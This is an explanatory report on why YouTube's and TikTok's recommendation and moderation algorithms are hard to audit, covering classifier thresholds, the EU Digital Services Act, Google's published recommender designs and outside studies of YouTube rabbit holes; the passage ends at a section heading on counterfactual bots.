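# Why video platforms' recommendation and moderation algorithms are hard to audit, and what access outside researchers have

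## How recommendation and moderation systems work, and what it means to audit them

YouTube and TikTok let anyone publish a video, and software largely determines what happens to it. A moderation system checks whether the video breaks the platform's rules and, if so, removes or restricts it. A recommender system picks and orders the videos that the platform offers each user. People do part of this work, but there are far too many videos for them to handle alone. Google, YouTube's owner, removed more than 20.7 million videos from the service in the second half of 2025. TikTok has over a billion monthly users and, according to its *Our approach to content moderation*, more than 40,000 people working on safety.

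Researchers, journalists and regulators want to know whether these systems make lawful speech hard to find, favour some political views or recommend harmful material to children. They can see little beyond the videos on their own screens. Auditing is the attempt to learn more by systematic testing. Because a test's findings depend on which part of the system it reaches, this section starts by following a single video through the system.

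### From upload to feed

Suppose a history teacher uploads a ten-minute video about 1930s propaganda, with close shots of original posters that contain several hate symbols. TikTok reviews videos automatically before publishing them. According to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, the software examines keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio, and its tools include vision models that detect hate symbols.

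A tool of this kind is a classifier, a model that assigns content a probability of belonging to a category, such as hate speech. The platform then chooses a threshold, the probability above which the classifier's output triggers an action. TikTok describes, in effect, two thresholds. A video goes up if the software finds no violation and goes to a human moderator if it finds a possible one. The software removes a video by itself only when confidence is high, and the company reserves this for clear-cut matters such as nudity. TikTok gives no figure for either threshold in the filing.

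Any threshold the platform sets will produce errors in both directions. A false positive is permitted content that the classifier wrongly flags, as it might flag the teacher's posters. A false negative is forbidden content that the classifier misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. There can be many false positives because most uploads break no rule. In a hypothetical set of a million videos, 10,000 contain hate speech, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 videos correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

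Some mistakes come to light when users object. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), online platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years. That total covers many services besides these two, and it leaves out the mistakes that nobody challenged. TikTok's filing reports that over 96 per cent of the content that its automated technology took down in 2024 was removed before anyone had viewed it. Nobody outside the company except the uploader had the chance to see those videos, so outside researchers could not judge whether they broke a rule.

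If the teacher belongs to the programme through which YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators, her video may face a separate check. YouTube's software compares it with the company's guidelines on what suits advertisers, usually within 20 minutes, and an icon then appears in her private dashboard. Green means that the video is eligible for most advertisements. Yellow means limited advertising, because brands can opt out of material that falls short of the guidelines. Red mostly means a copyright claim. Limiting or removing advertising on a video that stays online is called demonetisation. YouTube's *Understanding additional reviews for monetization* describes an experiment in which videos first rated yellow automatically get a further review, possibly by a person, which can take up to 24 hours.

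The recommender, which comes next, cannot score every video for every user while a page loads. Platforms begin with candidate generation, a quick, rough selection that cuts all their videos to a few hundred (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). On TikTok, only videos that have passed moderation can enter the pool for the For You feed, the app's main personalised stream, and TikTok excludes videos by account holders under 16.

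The recommender gives each candidate video a ranking score and sorts the videos by it. TikTok's models estimate how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip the video, among other actions, and combine the estimates into one score. The highest-scoring videos go into the feed, after a check that replaces adjacent videos that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. YouTube says it similarly combines the viewer's own history with how other people responded when they were offered the video. The teacher's video may therefore rank near the top for a retired librarian who watches documentaries and never reach the librarian's neighbour.

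The platform records whatever the librarian does next as an engagement signal, which the recommender learns from. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. For a new video, the recommender has to rely on the video's content and description. As more people watch, their behaviour matters more, and the recommender shows the video to people who resemble those who watched to the end. Viewers' behaviour can also lead platforms to revisit earlier decisions. TikTok may send a video with many views back to human moderators, and YouTube may change a video's advertising status because of how viewers interact with it.

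What counts as a mistake depends on whether a platform is removing a video, paying its creator or recommending it. Removal follows a written rule, and the answer is mostly the same for every viewer, though Google may block a video in a single country where it is illegal. Payment follows other rules, and Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists the standards for what may earn money separately from the company's general content policies. An auditor can compare both kinds of decision with the published text, but there is no such text for recommendations. The software counts only a wrong prediction of what a viewer would do as an error, and a feed that predicts perfectly may still be bad for the viewer or for an election. The auditor therefore has to bring a standard from outside, and Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues observed in *Auditing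 Algorithms* (2014) that there was no accepted standard comparable to the accounting standards financial auditors use.

In practice, recommendation and moderation decisions overlap. YouTube leaves what it calls borderline content online but recommends it less. TikTok can make a video ineligible for the For You feed without removing it. Narayanan says platforms increasingly include a hate-speech score in the ranking itself, so if a classifier scored the teacher's posters as possible hate speech, she could lose viewers even though no moderator had acted.

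Such demotion is hard to detect because reach varies widely even without it. Narayanan cites a 2022 finding that a TikTok account's most popular video gets, on average, 64 times the views of its median one. He also simulated a post that spreads as users reshare it. Cutting the chance that a user would see the post by 10 per cent barely changed its reach, while a 20 per cent cut reduced its reach tenfold. Resharing matters much less on YouTube and TikTok, so these figures do not apply there. But creators on those platforms also have trouble telling whether a collapse in their audience is due to a penalty or chance.

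### Why outsiders see so little

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. A company may keep it secret on purpose. The people it affects may lack the expertise to read code. And a model that has learned from data may be too complex for even its own engineers to follow, because its internal workings do not correspond to steps of human reasoning. Disclosure ends the secrecy, and training or hired experts can make up for the lack of expertise, but neither does much to make a complex model easier to understand.

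Narayanan objects to calling recommenders black boxes, because it is simple to understand what they predict and from which inputs. Sandvig and colleagues are more pessimistic about explaining a particular result by reading the code. Discrimination will not appear as a line that tells the program to treat one race worse, and it may arise only when the program runs on certain data. They point to Reddit, a discussion site that had published most of its ranking code, where expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. These views are compatible because they address different questions. Someone can know that TikTok's recommender estimates the chance of a like without knowing why it showed a particular video to a particular user.

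Video platforms add two difficulties to Burrell's three. One is personalisation. YouTube bases its recommendations on each viewer's past habits, device and time of day, so there is no standard version for a researcher to inspect. She can see her own feed, but she can see another viewer's only if that person or the company shows it to her.

The other difficulty is constant change. YouTube says its system is always evolving and learns from over 80 billion signals a day. *Auditing Algorithms*, a later review of the field by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), lists the short life of such content among the main obstacles to studying it. A finding can also go out of date because the company reads it and changes the system. Sandvig and colleagues recount how the economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2010 that Google's search engine always put the company's own health service first for health-related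 keywords. After the publicity, Google changed the ranking, so anyone who repeated the test would not have found the pattern, even though Edelman had been right.

### What the reasons for secrecy cover

Companies defend their secrecy as a way to prevent manipulation and protect trade secrets and users' privacy. These are real concerns, but they don't justify everything the companies withhold.

Manipulation is the most practical of them. Spammers who knew the exact ranking score could build videos to fit it, and people who knew a hate-speech threshold could edit their videos to stay just below it. Even Reddit kept one piece of its code closed to stop automated accounts from rigging votes. The risk of manipulation is a reason to keep live weights, keyword lists and thresholds from the public, but not from a few people who would see them in confidence. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed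 in 2010 that trusted experts hold algorithms in escrow, so they could examine the algorithms without making them public. Figures on what a system removed last year would also be of little use to a spammer.

Trade secrecy protects a company from having to give its code or trained model to a rival. Narayanan doubts that openness about the algorithms carries any competitive risk, because the big platforms' recommenders are similar and their engineers already describe them at conferences. His argument is stronger for the general design than for a trained model, which a rival could not rebuild without the same data. The secrecy objection applies to the algorithms themselves, not to records of which videos a platform showed and how often, since those records contain no code.

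A viewing history can reveal a person's illness, religion or sexual orientation, and removing the name may not prevent the person from being identified. Privacy therefore rules out publishing individual records and requires researchers who hold them to protect them carefully. It doesn't prevent platforms from releasing totals or publishing the rules of a ranking system, or users from choosing to share their own histories.

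YouTube has also argued that transparency "isn't as simple as listing a formula", because people would also have to understand all the data that feed the system. Sandvig and colleagues would agree, but this is a reason to widen access to both data and code, not to withhold either.

### Audits and their designs

The method for auditing platforms comes from research on discrimination rather than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists in the US housing department developed audit studies to detect racial bias in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and randomly chose which employer received which. If the CVs with the name Emily got more replies, the name was the cause. An independent audit of a platform applies this approach to software. People whom the platform neither chooses nor pays test its system and record the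 results.

The test has to be systematic because single cases mislead. In 2012 YouTube still let uploaders mark a video as a response to another one, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend it after that one. Some women marked videos with their cleavage in the preview image as responses to popular topical clips, and earned advertising money from the clicks. A single such recommendation could have many causes. If most people who watched the news got one, YouTube was recommending these videos to people because they were interested in politics, though nobody had broken a law or intended the outcome. Sandvig and colleagues offer this as a possibility that no one had measured, and measuring it would have required a count across many viewers and videos.

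Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the software, which can show the goals and rules engineers wrote into it. US regulators set a precedent for this kind of disclosure in 1984, after American Airlines had used SABRE, its reservation system, to list its own flights ahead of better ones. They required operators of such systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for ranking flights and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that the same remedy would be enough for a modern platform, whose behaviour depends on personal data as much as on code.

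User surveys can show what a range of real people see, or believe they see, in ordinary use. They cannot isolate a cause, and they rely on memory, which is unreliable. In some surveys on sensitive subjects, error rates have reached 50 per cent. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by using software that records the screen, or through data donation, in which users request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers.

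Scraping uses a script to send repeated requests to a platform and store the responses. It can show what the platform makes publicly available. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. However, researchers can learn little about a personalised feed from public pages.

A sock-puppet audit, which uses automated accounts that imitate users, can show whether one chosen difference changes what the recommender offers. This method comes closest to the experiment with the CVs. A researcher can create two accounts that are identical except for age, or except that one watches political videos, and compare their feeds. The method requires deception, and the false accounts may disturb the system under study. Whether the results hold for real users also depends on how closely the script's habits resemble a person's.

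In a crowdsourced audit, volunteers or paid helpers carry out set tasks and share what the platform shows them, which can reveal how results differ between people and places. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely because, as they read US computer-crime law in 2014, it was probably illegal to use a program that posed as a user, but not to hire people to do the same tasks.

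Apart from the code audit, all these designs study the system from the outside. They can record a recommender's output, but they can't reveal a classifier's threshold or the scores given to videos that nobody saw. A regulator with legal powers could demand both, but the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, found little agreement on what a regulator should inspect or how.

### The Digital Services Act

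The EU has since gone furthest in making access a legal duty. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022 and fully applicable since February 2024, covers online intermediaries that serve users in the EU. The strictest duties fall on very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users there. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) lists YouTube and TikTok among the 23 that did by February 2025. The Commission supervises these platforms' special duties alongside a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator. Online services must publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest must do so twice, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*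 (2026). Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are society-wide harms such as damage to elections, minors or fundamental rights. Every year they must undergo a statutory compliance audit, which the law calls independent although the platform chooses and pays the firm. They must also give internal data to vetted researchers, whom a Digital Services Coordinator has approved to study those risks.

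## What Google has published about YouTube's recommender

Google's engineers were describing YouTube's recommender in papers for other engineers long before the DSA required any disclosure. They explained the design down to the formula used to train the software, and reported how new versions did in tests on live users. YouTube's blog posts and help pages for the general public focus more on satisfaction and responsibility than on formulas. Outsiders can use these publications to trace how the aim of the ranking has changed since 2012, but they can check very few of the numbers in them.

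### Ranking by expected watch time

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, but a misleading title could attract a click from someone who left within seconds. In 2012 the company added watch time as a signal. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 per cent and that the company accepted the loss to give viewers more value. In a 2012 post, YouTube gave a more commercial reason. People were watching 4 billion hours a month on the site but several hours a day on their televisions, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do".

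*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a two-stage recommender built around watch time. In the first stage, candidate generation, a neural network turns a user's history into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each video has a vector of the same length, and the system retrieves the videos whose vectors best match the user's. In the second stage, another network ranks these videos by predicted watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video to a user.

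The engineers estimated that watch time with a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks. The method works in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take N impressions that look alike to the model, k of which led to a click. Ordinary logistic regression would learn odds of k/(N − k), clicks over non-clicks. In the modified version a click followed by T seconds of watching counts T times, while an impression without a click still counts once. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a click, training minimises

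−(T₁ + … + Tₖ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

and the minimum lies where

p/(1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ)/(N − k).

The true average watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. The learned odds are therefore too high by a factor of N/(N − k), which is close to 1 when clicks are rare.

Suppose 1,000 impressions bring 20 clicks, and those 20 viewers watch for an average of 300 seconds each, or 6,000 seconds in all. The odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1, while the true average is 6.0 seconds per impression. The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common, and at a click rate of 30 per cent it would be 43 per cent too high. A second video that gets 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but whose viewers watch for only 60 seconds each, averages 3 seconds per impression, so it ranks below the first despite getting more clicks.

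YouTube was already changing this design when the paper came out. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted a YouTube spokeswoman as saying the company altered the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, it also reported that YouTube had two new internal measures: total time on the site and "quality watch time". These affected search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations.

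### Several predictions and a hand-tuned score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described how YouTube ranked suggestions in the "Up next" panel, beside the video that is playing. Because people can click on or watch a video without liking it, the model predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and whether the user dismissed the suggestion. It made these predictions for each of a few hundred candidate videos, using inputs that included the video's title, thumbnail and content, and the viewer's demographics, device and location.

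A single network that predicts many outcomes can do worse on each, because what helps it predict clicks may interfere with predicting likes. Zhao and colleagues used a mixture of experts, a set of small networks ("experts") that all process the same input. Each outcome has its own gate, which assigns a weight to every expert. The model predicts that outcome from the weighted average of the experts' outputs, so predictions of likes and clicks can rely on different experts.

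In a live test, a version with eight experts raised the time people spent on recommended videos by 0.45 per cent and their survey ratings by 3.07 per cent, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the eight-expert version raised time spent by 0.1 per cent and ratings by 1.89 per cent, so size alone accounted for about three fifths of the improvement in ratings.

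The engineers also had to correct for a video's position in the list. People tend to click whatever is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks will score the old system's first choices too highly. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that estimates how much position matters on each type of device. The system uses this estimate in its predictions during training, but treats position as unknown when it ranks videos for real users. This raised engagement by 0.24 per cent. Outside researchers who work from people's viewing histories face the same bias and usually can't correct it, because a history lists what someone watched but not where it appeared on the page or what else YouTube offered. They would need exposure data, meaning records of everything YouTube showed the user, including what the user skipped.

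The system finally combines its predictions into one ranking score by what the paper calls weighted multiplication. Staff tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, but the paper does not give them, and different weights can put the same videos in a different order. For example, the model might predict 8 minutes of watching and a 2 per cent chance of a like for one video, and 4 minutes and a 6 per cent chance for another. If the score is simply the product of the two predictions, the second video ranks first, by 0.24 to 0.16. If the watch time is squared before multiplying, which is one way of giving it more weight, the first video ranks first, by 1.28 to 0.96. People at YouTube chose how much a like counts relative to watch time, and without the weights, an outsider who knew everything else in the paper could not work out which video comes first.

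An engineer outside Google could build the same kind of network and train it on other data, but only Google can repeat the live tests. Even with a copy of the model and its data, an outsider could not be sure how it behaves in use. Zhao and colleagues often found that results on stored data did not match results on live users.

### The move to language models

Older recommenders of this kind identify each video by an arbitrary number and store a vector for each one in a huge table. The baseline in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) was a production model whose neural network held only 0.4 per cent of the parameters. Nearly all the rest were in such tables. PLUM is Google's method for replacing the tables with a language model. It starts from Gemini, Google's family of models, and has three steps.

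The first step gives every video a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes based on its content. Software condenses the content into a vector, finds the closest match in a codebook of 2,048 entries, and subtracts that match from the vector. It then matches the remainder against a second codebook half the size, and continues in the same way. Videos with the same opening codes are broadly alike, and the later codes distinguish them. Training also gives similar codes to videos that the same people tend to watch. The history teacher's video about propaganda might therefore share its opening codes with other school lessons, or with videos by people who admire the posters, depending partly on which of these its viewers also watch.

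Next, the engineers train the language model further so that it can handle these codes as it handles words. Half the examples are users' viewing sequences, and half pair the codes with titles, descriptions and captions. In the last step the model learns to produce the codes of the next video a user will click, given roughly the last 100 videos watched and some context. For each click, the training loss is

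−r(user, video) × Σ log P(next code | context, history, earlier codes)

where r is a reward that the engineers designed by hand. In practice they use r to choose which clicks go into the training data, so clicks with a low reward seldom influence the model. He and colleagues do not give the formula for r. It has much the same role as the weights in the 2019 paper, since it is where staff decide which kinds of viewing the recommender should encourage.

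PLUM supplies candidate videos, which other models still rank. In a live experiment, He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to the pool and compared this system with one that got the same number of extra candidates from the best existing model. The changes were as follows (Shorts are YouTube's short vertical videos).

| Measure | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
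| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

The gains in satisfaction are small, and the paper reports them without margins of error. A direct comparison of the two models' suggestions better shows what viewers would notice. PLUM spread its recommendations over 2.6 times as many long videos as the old model did, and 13 times as many Shorts. People clicked its long videos 1.42 times as often but watched each for only 0.72 times as long. The product of these figures is about 1.02, so PLUM's long videos were hardly better than the old model's by the 2016 standard of watch time per impression. Viewers watched a larger fraction of them, which suggests that PLUM was choosing shorter videos.

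By October 2025, YouTube was using PLUM for both long videos and Shorts. The PLUM paper (He et al.) gives no launch date, so it can be hard to tell whether YouTube was already using PLUM during an outside test run shortly before October.

Google has also tried using language models to describe users in words. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for a commercial video platform with billions of users, which they do not name. The software groups the titles of videos a person has watched by subject. A small model, trained to imitate a larger Gemini model, then lists the person's interests and suggests related new ones, and the recommender looks for videos that match. A safety filter discards descriptions that touch on sensitive interests. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes using a language model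 to write reasons for the artists that YouTube Music suggests.

Descriptions like these could be useful to an auditor because a person can read them, unlike a vector. If users could download their own, they could see at least part of what the platform had inferred about them. They would not learn why a particular video came first, since the persona only helps to find candidates, which are ranked afterwards. A written reason can also sound convincing without being what caused the recommendation.

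### YouTube's claims about its own system

YouTube's public statements discuss matters that the papers barely mention, including how much people rely on recommendations and what the company does to limit the reach of some videos. Goodrow wrote that recommendations account for a "significant amount" of viewing, more than subscriptions or search, but gave no percentage. The official Japanese version of the post goes further, saying that most viewers arrive at videos through recommendations. Both versions can be true, but they leave the share anywhere between a large minority and nearly all viewing. An outsider would need YouTube's records of how each view began to check it. Researchers could estimate the share for volunteers who let them record their browsing, but not for the billions of other users.

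The company says it measures satisfaction by surveying some viewers, who are asked to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Not everyone answers, so a model predicts the missing responses. YouTube tests the model on answers that it kept out of the training data, which is a sound method, but Goodrow's post did not include the accuracy of the predictions or the share of viewers who respond. If satisfied viewers are more willing to fill in surveys, the predictions could be accurate for them and too high for the rest. Researchers could put the same question to their own sample, but they could not compare the answers with YouTube's predictions for those people.

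YouTube's most specific claims are about borderline content, which it defines as videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer of these videos, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake cure for a serious illness or claiming the earth is flat. The change began in the United States and applied to less than 1 per cent of the content on the site. The videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to subscribers of the channels that posted them.

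Evaluators outside the company rate a sample of videos according to public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors assess medical claims. Classifiers trained on those ratings then assess the remaining videos.

In June 2019 the company reported a fall of over 50 per cent in the United States, but two official versions of the announcement use different measures. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* gives the fall in watch time from recommendations, while the version on Google's India blog gives the fall in the number of views. By December, after more than 30 changes to the system, the reported fall had reached 70 per cent. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* defines this figure more carefully, as the average drop in US watch time from recommendations of channels that the viewer did not subscribe to. It compares four weeks in September and October with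 when YouTube first acted in January.

Nobody outside the company could reproduce that number, because it depends on which videos YouTube's classifiers label as borderline, and the company has not published the labels. Suppose people watched 100 hours of recommended borderline videos, and the classifiers recognised 60 of those hours. If those 60 hours fell by 70 per cent and the other 40 stayed the same, the total would fall to 58 hours, a drop of 42 per cent. The announcement also gives no figure in hours. Comparing January with autumn can't separate the effect of the new rules from changes in the news or in what people uploaded.

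The direction of the change is easier to test. Researchers could collect recommendations over several months, apply the public guidelines themselves and count the borderline videos. That would show what YouTube recommended, but not how long anyone watched.

Goodrow argued that YouTube has no commercial reason to promote such videos. When it demoted tabloid-style content, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. That result covers only tabloid-style content, and only YouTube has the underlying data. According to a YouTube fact sheet, by March 2021 the company had extended the borderline policy to every country where it operates, and it aimed to keep views of borderline content that came from recommendations below 0.5 per cent of all views. In June 2026 YouTube's *Recommendations* page referred to the reputation and quality of channels and to external evaluators but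 did not use the word "borderline", which may reflect a different policy or just different wording.

### What the publications leave out

Anyone who wanted to predict or explain a real set of recommendations would still lack the following:

- The weights in the ranking score and the formula for PLUM's reward. Without them, an outsider can't say how much watch time YouTube would give up for a better survey rating.
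- The training data. Zhao and colleagues mention hundreds of billions of log entries a day, but Google has not released the logs, so outsiders can't retrain the models or find out which groups of users they serve badly.
- The live configuration. The papers report which experiments succeeded, not which combination of models is now choosing videos for the homepage, the "Up next" panel or Shorts. YouTube said in January 2019 that it had made hundreds of changes in the previous year.
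- Demotions that follow from policy. The engineering papers do not cover the borderline rules, so it is unclear whether these remove candidates, lower their scores or do both. YouTube keeps adding rules of this kind. A recent one favours original clips over re-uploaded ones in Shorts, and Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, noted that the company gave no start date and no screen on which creators could check whether the rule had affected them.

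## Does YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos? What outside tests found

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept offering people stronger versions of whatever they were watching, so that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. This is usually called a rabbit hole, a run of recommendations that gets steadily narrower or more extreme. Researchers outside the company have tested the idea many times, with conflicting results. Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed the early work in *Systematic review* (2022) and found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. In several of the largest studies, however, researchers attribute most viewing of extreme videos to viewers' own choices.

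The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. People may drift towards extreme channels for reasons unrelated to recommendations. The recommender may offer extreme videos that hardly anyone clicks, and people who do watch them may keep the opinions they already had. YouTube also began recommending fewer borderline videos in January 2019, so a study from 2018 and one from 2023 tested different systems.

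### Comment trails and browsing records

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos to look for users moving between channels. They used "Alt-right" channels, which promote ideas such as a white ethnostate, to represent extreme content. The two milder groups were the "Alt-lite", whose members deny being white supremacists but flirt with similar ideas, and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. Large media channels served as a comparison.

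The researchers checked whether people who had commented only on the milder channels later commented on Alt-right videos. Of those they could trace from 2017, about 12 per cent had done so by 2018, compared with roughly 5 per cent of people who had commented only on media channels. Among the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018, about 40 per cent had earlier commented only on the milder channels. The 40 per cent figure is higher because the Alt-right audience was much smaller, so a minority of the milder channels' commenters made up a large part of it.

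A record of someone's comments can't show why they moved to different videos. They may have followed a recommendation, a link on another site or a friend's advice. People who comment may also differ from those who only watch.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019, a few months after YouTube announced its borderline policy. They then simulated a user who starts at an Alt-lite channel and follows five recommendations at random. The simulated user came across an Alt-right channel about 4 per cent of the time when following channel recommendations, and about 0.05 per cent of the time when following video recommendations. The second figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the many suggested videos from outside the researchers' list of channels. Neither figure takes personalisation into account.

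Browsing records include people who never comment. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors analysed the desktop browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer. Those who watched it tended to read similar material on other sites, which suggested that they were already interested in it when they came to YouTube. But an average can stay flat while a few people change a great deal, and the researchers did see some individuals radicalise, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the study.

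### Following recommendations wherever they lead

Sock-puppet audits can record the recommendations that browsing histories leave out. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 sock puppets. The puppets were not logged in, but YouTube could recognise them by their cookies. Each puppet was assigned a political leaning, from very left to very right, and watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with that leaning. It then recorded its homepage and followed "Up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

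The researchers estimated a video's politics from the Twitter users who had shared it. They counted how many well-known right-wing figures (R) and left-wing figures (L) those users followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L)/(R + L).

A video whose sharers followed 18 right-wing figures and 2 left-wing ones would score 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube adapted to the sock puppets' politics. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very-right sock puppets and very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. But there was hardly any sign of escalation. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the very right-wing videos that the very-right sock puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

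The results were more worrying when the researchers looked at recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classed as politically problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of the sock puppets came across at least one. Rare recommendations can still reach many people. If each recommendation had an independent 2 per cent chance of being problematic, about a third of users would get at least one after 20 recommendations. However, the channels ranged from white identitarian and QAnon to religious conservative and socialist, so a "problematic" recommendation was not necessarily an extremist one.

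Haroon and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2022, well after the 2019 changes. Its main limitation is that the sock puppets always followed YouTube's recommendations, while real viewers choose which videos to watch.

*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Ideological Bias* (Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested YouTube's recommendations with real people. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants logged into their own accounts, opened an assigned video and then always clicked the recommendation in an assigned position, such as the second, for more than 20 steps. The recommendations could therefore reflect their real viewing histories, but participants did not choose what to click. Brown and colleagues found a modest correlation between participants' politics and the slant of the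 recommendations, which leaned centre-right for everyone. The study could show what YouTube would offer someone who followed its recommendations this way, but not how often people do so.

Haroon and colleagues also reported a right-wing bias. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023). They used 360 bots, each with a new Google account and its own phone number, all registered as men between 30 and 40. The two teams used different kinds of account, training videos and ways of labelling politics, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

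### How the design of an audit changes its result

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested such choices by running sets of sock puppets at the same time, changing one feature of the audit, and comparing the recommendations. They probably ran the tests in 2022, since the recommended videos covered the dispute between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard.

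The number of steps made a large difference. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views right after the starting video, but 6 million ten steps later. The mix of channels also narrowed. Its entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 4.59 bits to 3.12, which is equivalent to going from about 24 equally common channels to 9. An auditor who stopped after one step could therefore report that YouTube promotes popular and varied videos, while one who continued for ten could report that it leads people towards narrower and more obscure material.

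The starting video also affected recommendations, and it had a larger effect than the 32 videos the sock puppets had watched beforehand. For sock puppets trained on fringe videos, recommended videos averaged 1.7 million views when the starting video was fringe and 4.9 million when it was popular. An audit that starts each trail with a partisan video, as Haroon and colleagues' did, partly measures YouTube's response to that video.

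Some shortcuts seemed harmless. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between watching 10 per cent of a video and watching a quarter of it, or between sock puppets that were logged in and those that used only cookies. But they compared only eight sets of recommendations each time, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

### What real viewers saw and clicked

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the YouTube videos that 1,181 consenting Americans opened between July and December 2020, and the recommendations beside those videos. They classed 322 channels as "alternative", meaning that the channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 as extremist.

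Chen and colleagues counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions in sequence. Their definition requires only one step to a more extreme type of channel.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
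| They did not subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

In the last row, rabbit holes look very rare as a share of visits but less rare as a share of people. If 3 per cent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users had the same experience, that would be 7.5 million people in about five months. This is a rough extrapolation, because the study covered adults using two desktop browsers and left out phones.

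Most participants never watched an extremist channel. Only 0.6 per cent of participants (about seven people) accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. For alternative channels, the figure was 1.7 per cent of participants. Viewers who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey spent more time on both types of channel.

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of the views of such channels. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, including other social networks and search engines. The earlier browsing study, which did not count search engines, put this share at 36 to 41 per cent. These findings support the idea that most of the audience went looking for the videos.

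The recommender still helped to supply them. When someone watched a video from an alternative channel, 48 per cent of the recommendations beside it led to another alternative video. A subscription also doesn't show how a viewer's interest began. In the 2020 data, someone who subscribed in 2018 because of a recommendation would look like someone who had chosen the channel independently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their rabbit-hole figures as lower bounds.

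### Counterfactual bots

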